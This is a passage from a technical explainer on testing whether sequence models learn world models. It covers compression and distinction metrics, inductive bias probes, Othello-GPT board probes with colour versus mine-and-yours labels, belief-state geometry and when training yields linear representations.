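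The three trained models scored almost the same as one another and as the true map on the older tests. But the shortest-paths model treated two routes to the same state alike in only a tenth of cases, even though a linear probe could read the current intersection from its hidden state 91 per cent of the time. The random-walks model separated different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states it still failed to treat equivalent routes alike.

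The inconsistency affected navigation. In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-paths model fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. For the random-walks model, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when they replaced half of its turns, and 74 per cent when they replaced three-quarters.

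They also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route would otherwise be invalid. The random-walks model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Occasional errors would not explain this, because the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate.

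Two Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, both did well on the older tests, but the championship model did poorly on compression and distinction. It scored 0.00 for compression precision and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When 10 per cent of moves were replaced with random ones, the championship model completed a legal game only 5 per cent of the time and the synthetic model 97 per cent.

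Varied data may give a model a better map, as the Othello result also suggests, but the amount of data could account for part of the difference. The random-walks model saw about 39 times as many symbols as the shortest-paths model. It was also much larger, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the noisy-paths model was just as large and did no better than the shortest-paths model.

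### What the scores depend on

Low distinction recall can mean that a model's map is flawed, or only that the model has learned to avoid legal moves that its training data rarely contains. Even an ideal predictor of shortest routes would reject legal turns that lead away from the destination. It would therefore reject most of the legal continuations in the true boundary and have low recall despite a perfect map. The same applies to a model trained on championship Othello games, since experts avoid most of the legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity note that theory only gives grounds to hope that a trained model will produce valid sequences, not that it will produce all of them.

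This objection does not explain the poor compression scores. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the taxi reached the intersection, so an ideal predictor would continue both prefixes in the same way. The detour results are also hard to explain by a preference for good routes, because the models then suggested turns where there was no street.

Compression is also a strict test because a single rejected symbol fails the pair of prefixes. No one can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 from the model after one prefix and checked whether it accepted each of them after the other. If the continuations average 50 turns, the model has to pass 1,500 checks. A model with an independent one in 1,500 chance of failing each check would still fail about 63 per cent of pairs. A score of 0.50 can therefore result from fairly rare disagreements.

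Whether two predictions disagree also depends on the threshold. The main results use ε = 0.01, so a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other counts as a disagreement, although the predictions are practically the same. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with other thresholds:

| Threshold ε | Random walks: compression precision | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest paths: compression precision | Shortest paths: distinction recall |
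|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

At the lowest threshold, the random-walks model accepts so much that it scores like the model that always accepts on both measures, with excellent compression and almost no distinction. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, which is fair if coherence means a perfect score. But at a threshold of 0.0001 the random-walks model does well on both measures, and a reader who saw only that row would think much better of it. Reporting the scores over a range of thresholds would be more informative than choosing one. The ranking of the models is more robust than the scores, because the random-walks model also did best overall when Vafa and colleagues defined acceptance by the model's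 top few predictions.

The method also needs a known finite automaton, which rules out most natural language and any scientific domain whose laws are unknown. Vafa and colleagues did test language models on three-person seating puzzles, by asking them in words whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

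Researchers can apply the same pair of ideas to hidden states. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that two prompts activate by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set. The result should be high for prompts that lead to the same automaton state and low for prompts that lead to different ones. This ratio measures similarity in activations rather than outputs, since two prompts could activate different neurons and still produce identical outputs.

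### How a model adapts to a new task

A model's outputs may be consistent with the true states on the task it was trained for, but the model may not use those states when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The method trains the whole model a little further on a small new dataset (fine-tuning) and examines how it generalises. Despite its name, it does not involve a probe on hidden states.

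For a domain with a finite number of states, the test starts by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1. It then samples 100 prefixes, gives each the label of its state, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. Repeating this with new random labels produces 100 datasets in total, with one fine-tuned copy for each. The test then collects each copy's predictions on prefixes that copy has not seen.

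In the two-column game, for example, the board with one disc in each column might get the label 1, and a dataset might include the prefix LR but not RL. A copy that generalises by board should predict 1 for RL as well. For a board that does not appear in the dataset at all, there is no right answer. Vafa and colleagues therefore do not measure accuracy. They measure how often a copy gives the same prediction for two prefixes, averaged over all copies and many pairs:

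R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB measures the bias towards distinguishing it. They roughly correspond to compression and distinction, respectively. Both are rescaled so that a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's.

They applied the method to Othello and to a simple world in which an agent moves left or right along a line with up to five positions. In Othello, two randomly chosen games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model that only recognised reordered lists would appear to track the board. To guard against this, they used 210 openings that all consisted of the same ten moves in different orders. The table gives the scores for three types of network. An LSTM is a kind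 of recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer design that also updates an internal state with each symbol.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
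| Mamba, not pretrained | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Pretraining on next-symbol prediction clearly helped the LSTM and Mamba on the line. On Othello, it did not improve the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, even though the pretrained networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Every network was more likely to make the same prediction for two different boards if those boards allowed the same moves. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the board itself, it often predicted a wrong board that had the correct set of legal moves. Grouping boards this way would be efficient for a network that has only ever had to predict moves. However, boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other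 ways, which would make similar predictions likely anyway.

A low D-IB is therefore not always a fault. Suppose a network represents every square perfectly and learns a weighted sum of the squares from a few labelled boards. It will usually give the same label to two boards that differ in one square. With random labels this lowers its D-IB, but for a natural function of the board, such as which player has more discs, it would be the right way to generalise. Vafa and colleagues partly address this problem by testing three natural functions, including that one, and report that networks with better inductive bias scores also learned these functions better.

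The Othello results are compatible with the synthetic-games model's near-perfect compression and distinction scores in the 2024 study, because a network can compute its moves from the board without having the board readily available for a new task. The 2024 scores describe a fixed model's outputs, whereas the 2025 scores measure the effect of further training.

In a physics experiment in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how an orbit continues, so these make up the state. Because this state is continuous, the 100 small datasets used random linear functions of it instead of binary labels. The fine-tuned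 copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. None of the formulas resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple learner that had the true state as its input, so the search could find the law.

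Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of the failure came from the way the positions were encoded. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so it began training with no information about which positions were close together. When they tested the published model, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from the symbols' learned vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without an accurate distance, the model had little chance of computing the force.

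They then gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not accumulate. When the network had access to 100 past positions, a linear readout of its hidden states recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it had access to just two positions, the readout recovered the force better than the ellipse parameters, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. They call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better over long periods.

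The reply gives a convincing reason why this model failed, and it shows that more than one set of concepts can support good predictions of the same data. The Keplerian network would fail a test for Newton's concepts even though its own concepts are correct. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset, with a single time step, and examined hidden states with linear probes. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would use the force when learning a new task.

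### Whether a model can state the rule

Liu and colleagues describe the knowledge their probes found as implicit, because the network does not write down Newton's equations. This follows how psychologists use the word, which depends on what the system can report. Unlike a chess model, a language model can state a rule, so a researcher can compare the stated rule with the model's predictions.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), a different group, made this comparison in *Beyond Prediction* using rules they had constructed. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and at most four of them affected its label, which was HELP or HURT. For instance, a rule might label an item HELP if and only if the first attribute was at least medium and the fifth at most medium. Other rules required any one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. There were 48 rules, and the models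 saw 100 or 200 labelled examples of each. A computer search over all permitted rules confirmed that 200 examples always fit only one rule, and that 100 examples did so in 47 of the 48 cases.

Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, first labelled new items directly. Their accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the model and the type of rule, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Each model then had to write down the rule. When applied to the same kind of items, the written rules had an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.63. In a paired comparison, they gave the wrong label for 32 to 39 per cent of the items that the models had labelled correctly.

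To check whether the models could state a rule but not apply one, Liu and colleagues gave them the true rule. Accuracy rose to between 0.64 and 1.00, depending on the model, the type of rule and the wording. The model that scored 0.64 reached 0.97 when the same rules were written as inequalities. Trouble with applying rules therefore explains at most a small part of the gap.

The stated rules' low accuracy seems to come mostly from having far too many conditions. The rules named between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes on average, and no model ever named exactly the right set. Suppose three attributes matter, all three conditions must hold, and the stated rule adds four irrelevant conditions that each allow two of the three levels. The stated rule still rejects every item it should reject, but it accepts only (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent, of the items it should accept, so its accuracy on a balanced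 set is about 0.60. If any one condition is enough, the same four additions make the rule accept nearly everything, and its accuracy drops to about 0.51. The reported accuracies for these two types of rule are 0.52 to 0.63 and 0.50 to 0.51, respectively.

The gap between the models' stated rules and their predictions is evidence that those rules do not describe how the models made the predictions. It does not show that the models had learned the right rule but could not state it, because their predictions were too inaccurate. A partial rule can produce the same accuracy. If three conditions must all hold and each allows two of three levels, a model that checks only one condition will label about 74 per cent of a balanced set correctly, which is close to what the language models achieved on rules of this type. The models might also have compared each new item with similar examples without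 using any rule.

When the prompt included a hint listing the relevant attributes and their permitted levels, most models stated most rules correctly, but the hint contained nearly the whole answer. Adding one false level to each condition in the hint reduced the score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type, even though the examples contradicted the false levels. This suggests that the models largely copied the hint. Asking them to reason first, or to criticise and revise their own rule, did not consistently improve the results.

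Liu and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both to state rules and to predict labels. They trained it on 3,000 rules that require a minimum number of conditions. It reached 0.97 for stated rules and 0.98 for predictions, and it did almost as well on the two types of rule it had not seen in training. When they trained it only to state rules, it stated 96 per cent of new ones correctly, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 0.64 to 0.50. It could then state a rule but not use it when asked for a label, the reverse of the original problem, though the training may just have disrupted its ability to answer in the other format. The four larger models are all several generations old, and newer ones may state such rules better without special training.

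Other work has found that models can describe what they have learned without being trained to describe it. Vafa and colleagues cite *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues report that language models can infer hidden structure from information scattered across their training data and describe it in words. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes a method for teaching a model a single new word. The researchers freeze the model and adjust only the vector that represents the word, until asking for an answer described by that word produces responses like those in a dataset. They then ask the model what the word means.

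In one experiment, Gemma-3-4B learned a new word from a dataset of very short answers, each a single sentence. It gave the seemingly wrong synonym "lack" for this word. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it replied with a few clipped words. Its reply was less terse when they asked for a single sentence. The synonym also worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls this check a *plug-in evaluation*, because it puts the model's own description back into a prompt and compares the resulting behaviour with the behaviour the learned word produces.

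"Lack" would be a wrong answer by the standard of *Beyond Prediction*, which requires the stated rule to agree with the true one, but it is a good answer by the plug-in standard, at least for the model that produced it. A person who read the word would learn very little about the dataset. A concept can therefore be explicit to the model, in that the model has a word for it that works, without being explicit to the researcher. The models also produced longer descriptions that were easier to understand. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description mentioned a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. Hewitt adds that nobody has yet established when models can describe what they have learned, and suggests that this may be harder when the concept is less closely tied to particular words.

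## Fitting a probe and comparing forms of readout

A researcher has to fit probes to a model's hidden states to learn in what form it represents a concept, because the model's outputs cannot show this. Researchers usually compare a linear probe with a small nonlinear one, training both on the same hidden states and labels. The result depends heavily on the choice of labels, as researchers found with models trained on Othello games.

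### The procedure

The researcher first runs the model on many sequences and saves the hidden state at each layer and position. A program labels each saved state with the true value of the concept at that point, such as whether there is a knight on f3 after the twelfth move. The researcher then trains a separate probe on each layer, because a network may compute a concept in a middle layer and discard it before the last.

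Next, the researcher sets aside some of the data for testing, keeping each sequence entirely in the training set or the test set. Two neighbouring positions in a chess game differ by a single move, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a flexible probe can score well by recognising the game. Splitting by sequence is still too lenient when different sequences often reach the same state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a stricter split for probes that read an agent's position in a grid world, whether it has a key, and the status of a door. 80 per cent of the distinct combinations of these values go to training and the rest to testing, so a test combination is new even if each of its parts appeared in training. This doesn't work when the probe predicts the state of a small automaton, since a classifier can't predict a label that was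 missing from its training data.

For a concept with several possible values, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W has one row of weights for each value, and b adds a constant to each value's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and keeps their order, so the probe's answer is the value with the highest score. If the concept is itself a number or a list of numbers, the probe is a linear regression that predicts Wh + b directly, and researchers usually report its accuracy as R².

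A small nonlinear probe has one extra layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h + b₂) + b₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the two coin flips a and b, each coded as +1 or −1, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 if the flips agree and 0 if they differ. A probe with two intermediate units can therefore read whether the flips agree, which no linear probe can read from a and b.

The two test scores together suggest how the layer holds the concept:

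| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | A weighted sum gives the concept, or something closely correlated with it |
| low | high | The layer holds the ingredients of the concept and the probe combines them, or the layer holds a related concept in linear form |
| low | low | The layer has lost the information, neither probe suits its form, or the probes had too little data |
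| high | low | Training of the nonlinear probe went wrong, since with enough intermediate units it could imitate the linear one |

What counts as high depends on how the same probes score on an untrained network or with random labels.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the move list shows which squares have discs but doesn't directly show their colours.

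Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its 60 symbols stand for the squares where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are filled at the start. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases for the first version and 5.17 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, they also trained a network on data without one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

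Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate over the eight layers:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong for 47 per cent of squares. The linear probes did much better than that, but they did barely better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation seems to be essentially nonlinear.

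They split individual pairs of hidden state and label at random, not whole games, so neighbouring positions from the same game could end up in both the training and test sets. This probably made little difference to the conclusion, because the probes on the untrained network had the same advantage and still did badly.

### Changing the labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random legal games, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") instead of by its colour. On 1,000 held-out games, linear probes classified 90.9 per cent of squares correctly at the earliest layer and 99.6 per cent at the best one. With the colour labels, linear probes never exceeded 75.0 per cent, while nonlinear probes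 reached 98.7 per cent.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent. The linear probe worked even on a single-layer Othello network.

The reason is the same as in the two-bit example. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black exactly when pm = +1. A network can therefore represent both m and p linearly even though no linear probe can read the colour from them. A nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply the two.

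This also explains the size of the linear probes' errors. Li and colleagues note that whether a square has a disc on it is a linear function of the moves so far. A probe that identified every empty square, about 53 per cent of them all, and guessed the colour of the rest would be right for 53 + 47/2, or about 76.5 per cent. The best linear-probe scores reported were 75.0 per cent by Nanda and colleagues and 79.6 per cent by Li and colleagues. It is unclear why they differ, but both are close to 76.5 per cent, so the linear probes seem to have learned little beyond which squares were empty.

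The original measurements were therefore sound, and the colour is still not linearly readable, but it was wrong to infer that the board as a whole is not. The same concept, "who holds this square", looked implicit with one set of labels and explicit with another, even though knowing whose turn it is is enough to convert between them. Fitting separate linear probes to black's turns and white's turns would probably have exposed the problem, because within each group black is either always the player to move or always the opponent.

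In hindsight, a researcher could have guessed the better labels from the rules of Othello. Swapping the colours of all the discs and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that only predicts legal moves therefore doesn't need to distinguish the two positions, and the mine-and-yours labels are the same for both. Researchers can look for such symmetries before fitting any probe.

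With enough freedom to relabel, almost any concept could be made to look linear. If a nonlinear probe reads the colour, for example, one could define the probe's last intermediate layer as the "concept". The relabelling in Othello is more convincing because it is simple, follows from the rules and applies in the same way to all 64 squares. But there is no general rule for when a label is natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity, linearly.

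They also found that a linear probe could read whether the latest move had flipped a given square, a concept few people would have listed in advance. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97 per cent. In late positions, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have a shortcut for the endgame, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Accurate board probes therefore don't show that every prediction uses the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues tested that separately by editing hidden states.

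### More models and single neurons

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When the models were trained on the full set of random legal games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help, and it often made the models worse when they were trained on fewer games. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

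Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, Yuan and Søgaard searched for a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's instead of probing for each square. They did this with and without matched examples and found that the aligned states were very similar. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy without matched examples and regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes had given. That conclusion seems too strong, because they compared the models' final layers. All seven models had learned to predict the same legal moves, so their final layers would be similar even if each model computed those moves differently. High similarity shows that the models share something, but identifying it as the board requires labels.

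In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) reversed the direction of the probe by predicting each neuron's activity from the true board. They used decision trees that reach each prediction through at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular square is empty or mine. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activity. Some of the neurons detect when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

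A linear probe for one square combines many numbers, whereas one of these neurons responds to a pattern of several squares. A list of concepts limited to the contents of single squares would miss what such neurons do. The other neurons in the layer may still follow rules that a tree with four questions can't express, such as a rule with five conditions.

### When theory says what to probe for

For some sequences, we can calculate the labels. In a hidden Markov process, such as the four-state source that Abdullah X used, an observer sees only the symbols and can at best assign a probability to each state. These probabilities form the *belief state*. The belief state is a concept in the sense used here, but the true state is not, because the prefix may not determine it.

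Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example, a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states. S₀ always emits 0 and leads to S₁. S₁ always emits 1 and leads to S_R. S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S₀. If η is the current belief and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

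η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 0. It came either from S₀, with probability 1/3, or from S_R, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In the first case the process is now in S₁, in the second it is in S₀. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀. The same calculation gives the other rows:

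| Prefix | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the empty prefix, 10 or 01, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 after 01, and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after 10. The next-symbol prediction is a weighted sum of the beliefs (the first plus half the third), so any linear probe that can read the beliefs can also read the prediction. The beliefs can't be recovered from the prediction, because it is the same in all three cases.

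Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes and fitted a linear regression from the hidden states to the belief states. For the first process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the last layer's 64 numbers. The pattern appeared gradually during training and collapsed to a point when they shuffled the labels. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs still worked on the other 80 per cent.

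The second process provides better evidence than the fractal from Mess3. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent. A linear probe therefore cannot show which one a network represents, and a network that predicts well has to compute the probabilities anyway. The second process emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they agree. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the beliefs that the regression recovered from the network matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that it did not need for predicting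 the next symbol.

This result came from a regression on all the layers joined together. The regression failed on the last layer alone, where the network can already have merged beliefs that give the same prediction. A researcher who probed only that layer might have concluded that the network did not represent the beliefs.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks. It also explains attention, which combines information from different positions in a transformer, as moving information within the space of beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange information. It derives that each agent's belief is a component of the belief about the whole system, which gives researchers labels to test for in multi-agent systems.

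Balcells and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models form belief states for a process that appears only in the prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. By the last quarter of the sequence, linear probes could recover the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so we can infer little from this range about harder ones.

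The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted the next letter only about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on the hidden states predicted the next letter better than the model itself, so the models seem to carry more information about the process than their final predictions use. The high R² might be partly due to recent letters, because they can largely determine the belief.

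*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the test to a model trained on text closer to real language, which another model produced under the influence of eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A regression fitted on 4,000 documents could read the belief over the eight states in 1,000 others. But the R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often without learning how one leads to the next. After enough text from one state, the belief is nearly certain, and a model only has to recognise the state. The difference between the models should be clearest just after a change of state, when the rules for moving around the ring matter most.

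### Nonlinear codes

Relabelling does not always reveal a simple linear code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored each position's symbol at a different order of magnitude rather than in a different direction. Larger networks had linear representations.

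A hidden state made of a single number is enough to show how such a code works. Let s₁ and s₂ be two symbols, each +1 or −1, and let the hidden state be h = s₁ + 0.1s₂, which can be 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 or −1.1. The sign of h gives s₁. But s₂ is +1 when h is 1.1 or −0.9 and −1 when h is 0.9 or −1.1, so any single threshold on h gets s₂ wrong in at least one of the four cases. To read s₂, one has to find s₁, subtract it from h and take the sign of the remainder.

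With two symbols, a small nonlinear probe can do this. With a long sequence and many possible symbols, reading a late position takes many such steps, and the small nonlinear probe may fail too. A network that repeats the sequence one symbol at a time can spread these steps over its outputs. Both probes can therefore score low even when the network can use the information.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle suits calculations such as "two days after Saturday", because counting past the end of the week leads back to the beginning.

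Whether a linear probe can read a circle depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Suppose a layer places day k, numbered from 0 to 6, at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). These points are the corners of a regular heptagon, so a classifier can separate each day from the other six with a straight line. But a linear regression that predicts the day's number reaches an R² of only 0.66, even if the circle is exact, because the first and last days are neighbours on the circle but six apart in the labels. If the labels are the sine and cosine instead, the R² is 1. The circle therefore represents the day linearly in the loose sense that some set of directions carries the concept, but not in the stricter sense that a single direction does.

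### When training produces linear representations

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a theory of when training makes a concept linear. The theory considers data with two yes-or-no concepts, for example shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). One can measure the direction from circles to squares among the red items, u_red, and among the blue items, u_blue. Yang, Saxe and Latham call the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue *abstraction*, or α. If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours.

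Abstraction affects how well a probe transfers from one context to the other. If a shape probe learns only from red items and the scores of the blue ones are roughly normally distributed, its error on blue items is approximately

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue items along the probe's direction. If the blue squares and circles are 4σ apart, the error is about 2 per cent at α = 1, 16 per cent at α = 0.5 and 50 per cent at α = 0.

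Othello-GPT fits this description well. If the concept is a disc's colour and the context is whose turn it is, the direction from white to black runs from "yours" to "mine" on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. In an idealised network, α would then be −1, and a colour probe fitted on black's turns would misclassify nearly every disc on white's turns.

For a simple network without nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues solve the training process exactly. At the end of training,

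α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

The ratio ν_x is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. If ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α ends at 1/3. If either ratio is zero, α ends at 1. A concept should therefore become fully linear if the correct output depends on it in the same way in every context.

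This may explain why Othello-GPT represents the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours", since the legal moves depend on those labels in the same way on every turn. But the theory assumes two concepts, symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal, so applying it to a transformer is a guess.

In the theory, more layers increase abstraction, and the size of the initial weights limits how high it can rise during training. Yang and colleagues also extend the theory to very wide nonlinear networks. They prove that two common nonlinear functions, including ReLU, reduce abstraction, so a concept is represented less linearly just after the function than just before it. They found signs of the same effect in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, where removing nonlinearities made linear probes generalise better. It may therefore be better, when possible, to fit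 a linear probe to the values just before a nonlinearity.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that this form of readout, at this layer and with this much data, did not recover the concept. Researchers can test directly whether the probe had too little data or was too small. If the test score is still rising as they add training examples, the probe needs more data. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes kept improving up to about 100,000 examples. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate with more intermediate units, so a low score from a very small probe may be due to its size.

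Balcells and colleagues fitted each regression to 1,000 positions, while the hidden states of their largest model contain 4,096 numbers. With more weights than examples, a linear regression can usually fit its training data exactly, even if the labels are random, so its training score can't show whether it has found a real relationship between the hidden states and the labels. That has to be tested on other positions, where the regressions with shuffled labels did very badly.

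Average accuracy can also hide where a probe fails. Li and colleagues' probes were most accurate on squares whose content had stayed the same for some time, but not for too long. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network stops tracking the full board because it has a shortcut, or uses a shortcut because it has trouble tracking the board.

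A researcher can measure how strong a signal the probe can detect by adding an artificial one to the hidden states. For example, they can choose a random direction, add a small multiple of it to the hidden state whenever a knight is on f3, and fit the probe again. If the probe misses even a large multiple, its failure on the original states is almost no evidence about the model.

A probe's failure on one concept is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds on a related concept under the same conditions. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed to decode whether a disc was black or white, but from the same layers they could decode almost perfectly whether it belonged to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). So neither a lack of information about the discs nor a general weakness of linear probes can explain the failure.

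## Ruling out the input and the probe as the source of the score

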